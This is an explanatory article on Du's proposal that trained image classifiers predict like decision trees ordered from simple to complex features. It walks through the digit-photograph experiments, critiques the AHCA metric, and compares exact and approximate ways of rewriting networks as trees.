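# Describing a Neural Network's Predictions as a Decision Tree from Simple to Complex Features

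## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and they are hard to work out from millions of weights, so researchers look for simpler descriptions that give the same answers. In *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees* (2023), the independent researcher Zhehang Du proposed that a trained network that sorts images behaves like a decision tree, using the simplest useful feature of the image first and more complex features only to choose among the labels that remain.

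### From an image to a label

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label photographs as cow, hen, seal or gull. A neural network classifier receives each photograph as a grid of numbers giving the colour at each point. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the results through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each label, and the label with the highest logit is the prediction.

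Logits can take any value. Where someone wants probabilities, a formula called the softmax converts them. If zₖ is the logit of label k, the probability of that label is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the labels. Logits of 3 for cow, 2 for seal, 1 for hen and 0 for gull become probabilities of about 64, 24, 9 and 3 per cent. The ranking never changes, so the logits alone settle the prediction.

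Training uses photographs that people have labelled. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes a few photographs at a time and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the network's error on them. The procedure doesn't specify which property of a photograph the network should base its decision on.

A feature is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses the word for a single input variable, such as the temperature in a table of weather records. Image researchers use it more loosely, because one pixel carries very little information. For them, a feature may be the colour of the background or the outline of an animal. Researchers choose these names, and a network may not contain any part that corresponds to "outline".

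A spurious feature is one that goes with the label in the training data without determining it. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, grass predicts "cow" in those images but fails for a cow photographed elsewhere. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an umbrella, which may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the picture shows sunshine. Yang and colleagues assembled 124 questions that invite this kind of error and tested 15 models that answer questions about images. The best model got 37.9 per cent right, where random guessing would get 40.7, while on ordinary questions the models scored between 64 and 85 per cent. The low score exaggerates the problem, because the questions were drawn from the mistakes of one strong model, GPT-4o, but it does show that large models of early 2025 still made errors of this kind.

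Spurious features, which are unreliable guides to the label, are often simple, but they can also be complex. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, built a set of digit images with one of each kind. The simple feature was the colour of the digit, which is easy to learn. The complex one was a watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns, which a network can use only by memorising the patterns.

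### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features even when complex ones predict the label as well or better. A common example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image-tagging service on photographs of cows. The service tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. Grass is a patch of colour and texture, while a cow's shape changes with pose and angle, so the service plausibly relied on the grass.

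A few photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also measured the effect using automatic wildlife cameras, each with a fixed background. A classifier mislabelled 19.06 per cent of animal photographs from camera sites seen in training and 41.04 per cent from new sites. When they cropped the pictures closely around the animals, the error rates fell to 8.14 and 19.56 per cent. Cropping removed most of the background, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so the background cannot be the whole explanation.

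Controlled experiments isolate the bias better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is enough except for polar bears, while shape is almost always enough but requires a more complicated rule. They built artificial data with the same structure and found that networks could depend entirely on the simplest feature. Their data included pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and the networks used only the digit. This neglect is not inevitable, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the photograph in the same pictures. Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple features to more predictive complex ones as the training set grew. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*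 (2026) reports the bias in people as well as networks. In that study, 207 people learned to sort drawings of bugs by a one-feature rule with two exceptions, and the networks were trained on the same sequences.

In Shah and colleagues' swan-like cases, the simple feature alone can classify all or most of the examples correctly. Du's proposal is about what happens when the simple feature isn't enough to do this.

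### A tree with four leaves

A decision tree is a classifier that uses a series of questions, where each answer determines the next question or the final label. The endpoints, which hold the labels, are called leaves. A branch is the part of the tree that follows a given answer, including the labels still possible there. Here is a possible tree for the four animals:

- Is the background grass or beach?
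  - Grass: is the animal a bird? If yes, hen. If no, cow.
  - Beach: is the animal a bird? If yes, gull. If no, seal.

Suppose that in the training photographs cows and hens always stand on grass, and seals and gulls always sit on a beach. Then this tree labels every training photograph correctly, and so does a classifier that ignores the background and recognises each animal by its shape. We can tell the two apart only by testing them on photographs that break this pattern.

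A confusion matrix records which mistakes each model makes, so it shows how they differ. The table has a row for each true label and a column for each predicted label, and each cell counts the examples with that pair of labels. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. In an example from Google, a model classifies 138 flowers of the species *Iris virginica*. It gets 109 right, mistakes 27 for *versicolor* and 2 for *setosa*. The accuracy of 79 per cent alone doesn't show that nearly all the errors are flowers mistaken for *versicolor*.

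Now give the animal tree 100 photographs of each animal, every one with the wrong background.

| True label | Predicted cow | Predicted hen | Predicted seal | Predicted gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, on a beach | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Hen, on a beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Seal, on grass | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gull, on grass | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The tree's accuracy is zero, but it never labels a bird as a mammal or a mammal as a bird. A classifier that used shape would put every image on the diagonal, and one that used only background could not choose between seal and gull for the cows on the beach.

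### The claim

Du generalises this pattern into a claim about image features ranked from simplest to most complex. The simplest feature that correlates with the training labels narrows the possible labels to those that appeared with it during training. If more than one label remains, the next simplest feature narrows them further, and a third feature matters only if more than one label is still possible.

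For two features the claim fits in a line. Let s(x) be the value of the simple feature in image x, and let L(s) be the set of labels that occurred with that value in training. Let c(x) be the complex feature, and let g measure how well it fits a given label. The prediction is

ŷ(x) = the label y in L(s(x)) for which g(c(x), y) is largest.

For the cow on the beach, L(beach) contains seal and gull. The cow's body fits "seal" better than "gull", so the prediction is "seal". "Cow" would fit better still, but the background has already excluded it, and on this account no evidence from the complex feature can reverse that.

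The tree ranks features by simplicity, regardless of their predictive power. In the animal example, the background comes first because it is simpler, even though it leaves two possible labels while the animal's shape determines the label. If the simple feature leaves only one label, the complex feature doesn't affect the prediction, so Du treats the total reliance on the simple feature that Shah and colleagues observed as a tree with only one level. The tree also depends on the training data, so adding enough images of cows on beaches would make L(beach) include "cow".

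The claim depends on what "simplest" means, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses several notions of simplicity that do not agree. Du supports the claim mainly with artificial images, such as digits combined with photographs, and warns that such a clean hierarchy may be hard to observe in practice.

If the description is true, it predicts the errors a network will make on inputs unlike its training data, including which wrong label it will give. An engineer who knew the training data and the ranking of the features could then list the dangerous inputs before anyone used the network.

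### Four statements that sound alike

"The network is a decision tree" can mean at least four things.

1. *Exact rewriting*: some tree reproduces the network's output on every possible input.
2. *Matching behaviour*: the network's predictions agree with those of a tree whose questions run from simple features to complex ones.
3. *Order of learning*: during training, the network picked up the simple feature before the complex one.
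4. *Order of computation*: each time the trained network processes an image, it extracts the simple feature first and then uses the complex one only to decide within the resulting branch.

Matching behaviour is the central claim and the one Du's experiments test. It follows from order of computation, because a network that works through the tree's questions in sequence gives the tree's answers. But a network could give those answers without working through the questions in that sequence. Neither exact rewriting nor the order of learning is enough to establish matching behaviour.

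*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that exact rewriting is possible for every feedforward network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the calculation is a linear formula, so a tree can test the units in turn and store the right formula at each leaf. The proof works for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training, so it cannot show that grass comes before shape. The questions in such a tree compare weighted sums of pixel values with a threshold, and they need not correspond to anything a person would name. Matching behaviour does not guarantee exact rewriting, because a network can agree with the animal tree about the label of almost every photograph while its logits vary in ways that the four leaves do not capture.

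There is good evidence about the order in which networks learn features. *Position* (2026) brings together studies in which networks first learn differences between class averages, then how pairs of values vary together, and only later more complex statistics. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports that image classifiers learn features common to many classes faster than those specific to one class. But the order in which a network learned its features does not determine how it uses them after training. A network might depend on grass early in training and on the animal's shape by the end. Networks can also learn features in different orders and reach the same solution. In a mathematical analysis of simplified, linear networks, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the solution one by one, starting with the strongest. A variant called spectral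 gradient descent learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes the weakest first. Both methods eventually learn every component, and the order cannot always be inferred from the finished solution.

A network can make the same predictions as the tree without computing the features in the tree's order. That order is the easiest thing to read into the results, because a network processes an image in layers and one can picture the early ones settling the first question. But suppose a network works out background and shape side by side and adds up their contributions at the end. If a beach adds ten points to the logits of "seal" and "gull", and shape never adds more than one point to any label, the network labels the cow on the beach a seal, as the tree does. Detecting the simple feature first also doesn't guarantee the tree's predictions. A network could detect grass in its first layers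 and still give shape the larger say in the final score. Shape would then do more than choose within a branch, and the predictions could differ from the tree's.

Du uses more than one of these meanings. Du writes in the title that networks *are* implicit decision trees, but writes in the conclusion that they "exhibit behavior similar to decision trees", which is a claim about matching behaviour. Du then adds that networks "might predict through several implicit stages". This is a conjecture about the order of computation, and a confusion matrix cannot settle it because it counts only final labels.

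## The experiment with combined digits and photographs

To test whether a network's predictions match those of a decision tree, Du built images in which the simple feature narrows down the label but does not determine it. Du calls this method imbalanced label coupling. Du revised the 2023 paper in 2024 as *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, which was a poster at a workshop on optimisation for machine learning.

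### Joining a digit to a photograph

The simple feature in the main dataset is a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small black-and-white digit images. The complex feature is the object in a photograph from CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

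Du builds the dataset in four steps:

1. Take two digits, 1 and 2, and four classes of photograph: automobile, cat, dog and truck.
2. Couple each digit to two classes. Digit 1 goes with automobiles and cats, digit 2 with dogs and trucks.
3. To make a training image, join a photograph to the digit that goes with its class, and give the result the photograph's label. A cat joined to a 1 has the label "cat".
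4. To make the test images, join photographs of all four classes to both digits.

The coupling is imbalanced because each digit is paired with two labels, while each label is paired with only one digit. A classifier that used only the digit could get at most half of the training images right, whereas the photograph always determines the label. Shah and colleagues had paired each digit with a single class of photograph, so in their data the digit also determined the label.

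Du joins the two pictures by concatenating their channels. A colour photograph has three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and the digit supplies further values at the same positions. This is like laying a digit drawn on a transparent sheet over the photograph, except that the network receives the two as separate numbers, so neither picture hides any part of the other.

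Two digits and four classes make eight pairings, only four of which occur in training. The table gives the label that a tree would predict for each pairing if it split on the digit first and then picked the remaining label that best fits the photograph.

| Photograph | With digit 1 | With digit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | automobile (in training) | truck (new) |
| Cat | cat (in training) | dog (new) |
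| Dog | cat (new) | dog (in training) |
| Truck | automobile (new) | truck (in training) |

The new pairings form a conflict test, in which an input's features point to different labels. When a photograph of a dog is paired with a 1, the photograph points to "dog" but the digit rules that label out. A network that used only the photograph would predict "dog", while one that used only the digit would have no reason to prefer "cat" to "automobile". The tree predicts "cat", because a dog looks more like a cat than like a car.

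Each digit goes with one vehicle and one animal, so whatever the photograph shows, one of the two remaining labels is a reasonable match. If Du had paired digit 1 with both vehicles and digit 2 with both animals, a dog with a 1 would have left a choice between "automobile" and "truck", and the tree would have made no clear prediction. In the 2023 version, Du suggests using this approach to measure how similarly the network treats different classes. The test would add the simple feature that goes with dogs and trucks to cat images, then count how many the network labels "dog" and how many "truck".

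### Which labels the network gave

Du trained a ResNet-18 on this dataset for 150 epochs, or passes through the 20,000 training images (5,000 per class). ResNet-18 is a widely used image classifier with 18 layers of weights, most of which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns.

The network labelled 99.73 per cent of the test images with digit 1 "automobile" or "cat". Half of the images with that digit showed dogs or trucks, so a network that relied on the photograph would have put only about 50 per cent in that branch. Of the dog images in that branch, the network labelled 99.00 per cent "cat". A network that chose between the two labels at random would have labelled only half of them "cat".

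The network made the same kind of error with digit 2, tending to label cats as dogs and automobiles as trucks. The photograph therefore still affected the prediction after the digit had ruled out the correct label, as it should within a branch of a decision tree. Because each label corresponds to one combination of digit and broad kind of object, these predictions do not show which of the two comes first in the tree.

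The main dataset is weaker evidence than it looks for Du's claim that simplicity outranks predictive power. Du trained another network on the photographs without digits. It gave the right label to 87.75 per cent of the test photographs and the right broad kind, vehicle or animal, to 98.30 per cent. So about 86 per cent of its errors were confusions within a kind, such as cat with dog or automobile with truck, which the digit removes. On images that follow the training pattern, a network that uses the digit can be more accurate than one that ignores it, so favouring accuracy could lead to the same behaviour as favouring simplicity.

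### Reversing the roles and adding patches

Du's other datasets help distinguish between the two explanations. Du calls the feature that appears with several labels the coarse feature, and the one that determines the label the fine feature. In the main dataset, the digit is coarse and the photograph is fine. The reversed dataset swaps these roles, so each class of photograph appears with several digits, and the digit determines the label.

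On a test set with every pairing of digit and photograph, the network gave the label that matched the digit 99.24 per cent of the time. Networks therefore do not always use the coarser feature, which here is the photograph, to exclude labels. The tree account predicts this result because the digit is simpler than the photograph and leaves only one label. But a preference for accuracy also predicts it, because a network that classifies digits this well gains almost nothing from using the photograph.

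The evidence from corner patches is harder to explain by accuracy. A patch is a black image with one of its four corners white. All patches with the same white corner are identical, so a network can recognise each type from a few pixels. Du first made the patch the coarse feature and let the digit set the label. On the reversed dataset, a network had already read digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy, so it could have ignored the patch and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on familiar pairings.

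It labelled only 49.96 per cent of the test set correctly. A tree that split on the patch first would score 50 per cent if half of the test pairings were familiar, because it would label those correctly and every new pairing incorrectly. A simpler feature that only narrows down the label had thus taken priority over one that nearly determines it. This is the study's best support for Du's claim that simplicity matters more than predictivity, which is how often a feature used alone gives the right label on the training data.

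When Du swapped the roles again, so that the patch set the label and the digit was coarse, the network followed the patch in 100.00 per cent of cases.

The network used the digit to rule out labels when it was combined with a photograph, but when it was combined with a patch, the network used it to choose among the labels that the patch had left. A feature's place in the tree therefore depends on whether it is simpler than the other features in the same image, because a fixed level of difficulty would not explain both results.

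Du also combined patches, digits and photographs in one dataset. With three features, a tree has two rounds of exclusion before the final choice. Suppose that a patch had occurred with four labels in training, and digit 1 with two of those four. The patch would narrow the options to four labels, the digit would narrow them to two, and the photograph would determine the final choice. Du reports the hierarchical pattern here as well. This case is more demanding than any pair of features because, within the same network, the digit has to take priority over the photograph but not over the patch.

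### Features that share one picture

In all of these datasets, the simple feature comes from a separate picture. Real images are not divided this way, since an animal's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Du also made two datasets in which both features belong to the same picture.

One experiment uses only MNIST digits, with black and white reversed for half of them. The background color is then the simple feature, and the digit's shape is the complex one. For example, the training images might show 0 to 4 in white on black and 5 to 9 in black on white. Given a 3 in black on white, a tree that starts with the background would rule out "3" and choose among 5 to 9, perhaps picking 8 because its curves are similar. Du found the hierarchical pattern in this experiment too, although the background and the shape were not separate parts of the input.

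The other dataset uses corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced the corruptions to measure how well image classifiers work on imperfect pictures. They include noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, each at five levels of severity. Du paired the ten classes in their standard order: airplane with automobile, bird with cat, deer with dog, frog with horse, and ship with truck. The classes in a pair share a corruption, which serves as the simple feature. The network should then classify a cat with the deer and dog corruption as a dog.

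The ResNet showed the hierarchical pattern here too, although these photographs are a harder test for the tree than the joined pictures. A corruption damages the photograph, so it removes some of the detail the network would need to choose within a branch. Many new pairings also have no natural answer. For example, a frog with the corruption used for ships and trucks resembles neither a ship nor a truck. It is also less obvious that a corruption is the simpler feature, because a slight blur changes every photograph differently, while a white corner is always the same few pixels. If the corruption is about as hard for the network to detect as the object, the tree account doesn't clearly rank the two features.

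The result matters more than its place in the study suggests, because the corrupted photographs resemble ordinary images more closely than Du's other datasets do. They are also the only dataset in which the simple feature alters a natural photograph.

Du repeated these experiments with a multilayer perceptron to test whether the pattern depends on the type of network. The perceptron had ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, with every unit receiving input from every unit in the previous layer. Unlike ResNet-18, it has no built-in filters for local patterns, so a similar result would suggest that those filters do not cause the hierarchical pattern. Du observed the pattern again, but it was fainter than in ResNet-18 on the corrupted photographs.

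### Two scores for the pattern

A confusion matrix shows these patterns in detail, but comparing several matrices by eye is imprecise. The 2024 version condenses each matrix into two scores.

The Prediction Consistency Score, or PCS, is the share of test images that receive their true label, averaged over the labels:

PCS = (1/K) Σ_y (correct predictions for label y) / (test images with true label y)

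where K is the number of labels. Since each of Du's labels has its own fine feature, PCS measures how far the predictions follow the fine feature. The accuracies of 99.24, 49.96 and 100.00 per cent above are PCS values.

The Average Hierarchical Classification Accuracy, or AHCA, is meant to measure how well the network uses the fine feature within each branch. Take all the test images with true label y and coarse feature s. Among the labels L(s) that occurred with s in training, find the one that the network gives to these images most often, and let A be the share of the images that receive it. The score compares A with the result of random guessing in the branch:

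HCA = (A − 1/|L(s)|) / (1 − 1/|L(s)|)

where |L(s)| is the number of labels in the branch. AHCA is the average of these values. With two labels in a branch the formula reduces to 2A − 1. If all the dogs with digit 1 become cats, A is 1 and the score is 100 per cent. If half become cats and half automobiles, A is 0.5 and the score is zero. If all of them stay dogs, no prediction falls in the branch, so A is zero and the score is −100 per cent.

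Du reports these values for the four datasets with two features:

| Du's name for the dataset | Coarse feature | Feature that sets the label | AHCA (%) | PCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | photograph | 93.65 | 49.35 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | photograph | digit | 0.93 | 99.24 |
| Patch-MNIST | patch | digit | 78.05 | 49.96 |
| MNIST-Patch | digit | patch | 0.00 | 100.00 |

The printed formula for AHCA doesn't specify whether to count the images for each digit separately or pool them, but only separate counting fits the reported values. If we pooled the cats with digit 1 and the cats with digit 2 in the main dataset, half of them would be labelled "cat" and half "dog". Neither branch of a perfect tree contains both labels, so A would never exceed 0.5 and the tree would score zero, whereas Du's network scored 93.65.

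Separate counting also explains the zeros in the table. In the MNIST-Patch dataset, the network always classifies by the patch. For each digit, the patches that accompanied it in training score +100 per cent. The others score −100 per cent because the network gives those patches their true labels, which lie outside the branch, so the average is zero. Du takes the low AHCA on this dataset as a sign that the network largely ignores the complex feature. That interpretation is correct here because the digit is both the complex feature and the one that would define the branches.

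The 99.00 per cent figure for dogs with digit 1 is above the average for new pairings, which can be calculated from the scores. With two labels in each branch, an AHCA of 93.65 means that the most common label in a branch received an average of 96.8 per cent of the images across all eight pairings. A PCS of 49.35 means that the network labelled about 98.7 per cent of the images in familiar pairings correctly, since it almost never gave the true label in a new pairing. In the four new pairings, the most common label must therefore have received about 95 per cent of the images on average, still far from the 50 per cent expected from random choice.

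For patches and digits, the same calculation gives only about 78 per cent in the new pairings, if each patch goes with two digits. This is weak evidence against the tree. "Dog" is an obvious substitute for "cat", but a handwritten digit may look equally like both of the remaining digits, and the choice between them may vary with the handwriting. A tree can split such images between the two labels and still always choose one that goes with the patch.

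### A network that ignores the photograph

According to Du, a high AHCA indicates that the network consistently uses the complex feature within each branch. We can check this with an imaginary network that doesn't use the photograph and labels every image with digit 1 "automobile" and every image with digit 2 "dog".

The imaginary network labels every cat with digit 1 as an automobile. "Automobile" belongs to the branch for digit 1, so A is 1 and the score is 100 per cent. The same happens for every other class and for digit 2, because the most common label in the branch always receives all the images. The imaginary network therefore gets an AHCA of 100 per cent, higher than Du's real network, without using the photograph.

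The formula is flawed because it uses the most common label in the branch, whether or not that label suits the photograph. AHCA measures whether the network stays inside the branch and treats each class uniformly. It can't distinguish a network that classifies dogs as cats from one that classifies them as automobiles.

PCS does detect the imaginary network. That network labels automobiles correctly when they come with digit 1 and dogs correctly when they come with digit 2, which is half of the time in each case. It never labels cats or trucks correctly, so its average across the four classes is 25 per cent. A perfect tree labels every familiar pairing correctly and scores 50 per cent. Du's network scored 49.35 per cent, so the two scores together rule out the possibility that it gives each digit a fixed label.

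Two models can behave differently and still have the same AHCA and PCS. A network could label every familiar pairing correctly but label dogs with digit 1 as automobiles and trucks with digit 1 as cats, with the corresponding swaps for digit 2. Its AHCA would be 100 per cent and its PCS 50 per cent, the same as the tree's. But this network does use the photograph, although in the new pairings it picks the label that fits worse.

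Du also measures whether a prediction is semantically correct, meaning that it gets the broad category right. For a photograph of a dog, "cat" is semantically correct but "automobile" is not. The table compares the networks on all three measures.

| Network on the main dataset | AHCA (%) | PCS (%) | Right kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tree, digit first | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| One fixed label for each digit | 100 | 25 | 50 |
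| Random choice between the digit's two labels | about 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Familiar pairings right, worse-fitting label in new ones | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Photograph only, no errors | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Du's trained network | 93.65 | 49.35 | 96.83 |

Only the perfect tree comes close to Du's network on every measure. Du measured how often the network's predictions were of the right kind as part of a different experiment, which retrained the network's last layer with the method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) and recovered some of the lost accuracy. The measurement is of the network before that retraining, and it agrees closely with the AHCA value. If 96.8 per cent of images go to the most common label in the branch, and that label is nearly always of the right kind, about 96.8 per cent of predictions should be of the right kind, and Du measured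 96.83 per cent.

The weakness of AHCA doesn't overturn the main result, because the individual percentages and the confusion matrix also support that result. On a new dataset, though, a network that has learned nothing from the complex feature could still get a high AHCA. Counting how often the network picks the label that best fits that feature would be safer than relying on AHCA alone.

### The limits Du names

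Du names the artificial data as the main limitation, and these data do favour the tree. In training, digit 1 never accompanies a dog, so no example penalises the network for treating "dog" as impossible whenever it detects a 1. Natural data usually contain exceptions, like the occasional cow on a beach. A strict tree would have to stop ruling out a label after a single exception, whereas a network might only become slightly more likely to give it. Du's main dataset can't distinguish these responses because its coupling has no exceptions.

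Du also offers no theory of why training should produce this behaviour, leaving that to future work. Later research supplies parts of one. Marty and colleagues treat learning as compression, in which a network minimizes the sum of its rule's complexity and its prediction error. The network adopts a more complex feature only when the feature reduces the error by more than it increases the complexity. On that view, Du's main result is unsurprising, because reading a digit and telling vehicles from animals is probably a simpler rule than telling cats from dogs and automobiles from trucks, and it fits the training labels just as well.

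*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* instead analyses the course of training. It explains mathematically why several kinds of network learn increasingly complex solutions, where a simple solution is one that needs few hidden units. This helps to explain why a network would learn the digit early, but not, by itself, why the digit can still exclude a label that the photograph clearly supports after 150 epochs of training.

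## What it means to write a network as a decision tree

Caglar Aytekin's *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) is about rewriting a network exactly as a tree. Du's later paper, originally titled *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees*, makes a different claim, about matching the network's behaviour. Other researchers fit a small tree to a network's outputs and accept that the tree's outputs will sometimes differ from the network's.

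### One question for each unit

A small example shows how exact rewriting works. A ReLU unit is "on" when it passes its input through and "off" when it outputs zero. Here is a network with one input number, x, and two units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

The first unit is on when x is above 0, and the second is on when x is above 1, so this tree computes the same function as the network:

- Is x above 0?
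  - No: the output is 0.
  - Yes: is x above 1?
    - No: the output is x.
    - Yes: the output is x − 2(x − 1), which equals 2 − x.

Two yes-or-no questions have four combinations of answers, but the tree has only three leaves because any number above 1 is also above 0.

In a deeper network, the later questions depend on the earlier answers. Suppose a unit in a second layer receives f(x) and turns on when f(x) is above 0.5. If x is 0 or less, f(x) is 0 and the unit stays off. If x is between 0 and 1, f(x) equals x, so the question is whether x is above 0.5. If x is above 1, f(x) equals 2 − x, so the question is whether x is below 1.5. Three units allow eight combinations of on and off, but only five occur here.

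For images, each question is about a weighted sum of pixel values. Such a tree is called oblique because its dividing lines can run at any angle, not just parallel to an axis. A network with m units produces a tree with m questions on each path and up to 2ᵐ leaves.

The leaves of these trees hold formulas, whereas each leaf of an ordinary classification tree holds a fixed answer. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, removed this difference by designing networks whose output depends only on which units are on. They proved that this class of networks is equivalent to the class of oblique decision trees. A network with M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves because all the branches share the same weights.

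### An order that ignores complexity

For a very small network, the exact tree can be informative. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. The units shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. The tree had 16 leaves, but only five remained after Aytekin removed those whose conditions could not all be true. Each remaining leaf held a straight line. The lines meet at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, so the network did not learn that x² is symmetric around zero. The tree also shows how the network fails outside its training range. The network computes 3.47x − 2.83 for every x above 1, so it gives about 11 instead of 16 for x = 4.

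Such trees soon become too large to read. Aytekin points out that a first layer with 64 filters already gives 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. A ReLU perceptron of the size Du used has 10,240 hidden units, so the upper limit on its number of leaves has more than 3,000 digits. No input can reach many of those leaves, and the 20,000 training images in Du's main dataset can reach at most 20,000 of the rest. Aytekin extends the argument to smooth activation functions, but a single unit then needs infinitely many branches, which Aytekin concedes may not be useful.

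The questions in an exact tree follow the order of the layers, because the answers for earlier layers determine the exact form of later questions. Questions within a layer can come in any order, so the tree for f(x) could also have started by testing whether x is above 1. The procedure does not measure the complexity of a feature. In Du's main dataset, the digit and the photograph enter the network together, and a first-layer unit normally adds up weighted values from both. Even the first question in the exact tree is therefore likely to mix the two features that Du's tree separates.

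*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formalises Aytekin's observation about the conversion and lists finding and storing all the regions as a remaining challenge. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves a similar theorem for fully connected networks with a single output. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* also describes the layers as a "hierarchy of concepts", in which the first layer divides the inputs into groups and the next layer refines them. These "concepts" are just regions of the input space, and the early ones need not be simpler in any sense relevant to Du's claim, although the two descriptions sound alike.

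The conversion works even for an untrained network, so it is not evidence that a trained network gives the digit priority. To support Du's claim, we would also need to show something about the leaves, for example that nearly all images with digit 1 reach leaves where "automobile" or "cat" has the highest logit. Du's test shows this by running the network, without building the tree.

### Matching a tree's labels without matching its scores

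In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) proves a result that seems to suggest the opposite. A network with one hidden layer, even an infinitely wide one, cannot exactly reproduce a hard tree if the total size, or norm, of its weights is limited. A hard tree is one whose output jumps between 0 and 1 at the boundaries of its branches.

With a single input, the norm depends mainly on the total change in the function's slope. The slope of f(x) above goes from 0 to 1 and then to −1, a total change of 3. Suppose instead that a hard tree outputs 1 when x is between 0 and 2, and 0 elsewhere. A network can approximate the jump at 0 with a steep ramp of width w. The slope rises from 0 to 1/w and then returns to 0, a total change of 2/w. This total grows without limit as w shrinks towards zero, so the hard tree has an infinite norm.

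This does not conflict with exact rewriting, because the tree we get by rewriting a ReLU network has a continuous output, as the network does. The formulas in neighbouring leaves agree at the boundary between them. A hard tree has a fixed value at each leaf, so its output must jump from one value to the next. Kumar shows that with several inputs, replacing each jump with a ramp or an S-shaped curve can still leave the norm infinite. Blurring the whole tree makes the norm finite, but Kumar's bound on it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

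The labels are much easier to match than the scores. The function f(x) is above zero exactly when x is between 0 and 2. A classifier that outputs "yes" whenever f(x) is positive therefore gives the same labels as the hard tree, with a norm of only 3. Kumar proves a general version for boxes in any number of dimensions, using a smooth score and a fixed threshold.

Kumar's result does not refute Du's claim, because that claim is about labels. The result also does not cover ResNet-18, which has many layers. But it is a reason not to assume that the logits follow a tree. A network can choose the same labels as a hard tree while its logits rise and fall gradually, without ever ruling anything out.

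### Small trees that imitate large networks

Because exact trees are usually too large to read, researchers often settle for a smaller tree that approximates the network. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, introduced one such method, TREPAN, in the mid-1990s. TREPAN replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's labels, then grows a tree by expanding the branch where agreement with the network has the most room to improve. It considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question in the tree. If too few training examples reach a branch, TREPAN generates new inputs that would also reach it and runs the network on them.

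Craven and Shavlik measured success by fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the tree and the network give the same label:

fidelity = (number of inputs with the same label from both) / (number of inputs tested)

Accuracy compares a model with the true labels, whereas fidelity compares the tree with the network, including the network's mistakes. Craven and Shavlik report both for four problems, with trees of at most 15 questions:

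| Problem | Network accuracy (%) | Tree accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The promoter tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network. With two possible labels, two models that are right 90.6 and 87.6 per cent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree on about 80.5 per cent of inputs. The promoter tree's fidelity was only about five points above this baseline. For the voting data the same baseline is about 84 per cent, so the tree's fidelity of 95.9 per cent means that it also reproduced many of the network's mistakes.

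Even a tree with high fidelity may not show how the network reaches its answers. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, write that their tree "works in a completely different way" from the network. Each question in a soft tree gives a probability of going left or right instead of a firm answer, so gradient-based training can adjust all the questions at once. On MNIST digits, a soft tree trained on the true labels reached 94.45 per cent accuracy, and one trained partly on the predictions of a network that scored 99.21 per cent reached 96.76 per cent.

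The shape of that tree depends partly on how it was fitted. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty that encouraged each question to send about half of the examples down each branch, because training otherwise tended to get stuck. A question can therefore appear near the top because it divides the data evenly, whatever role the feature plays in the network.

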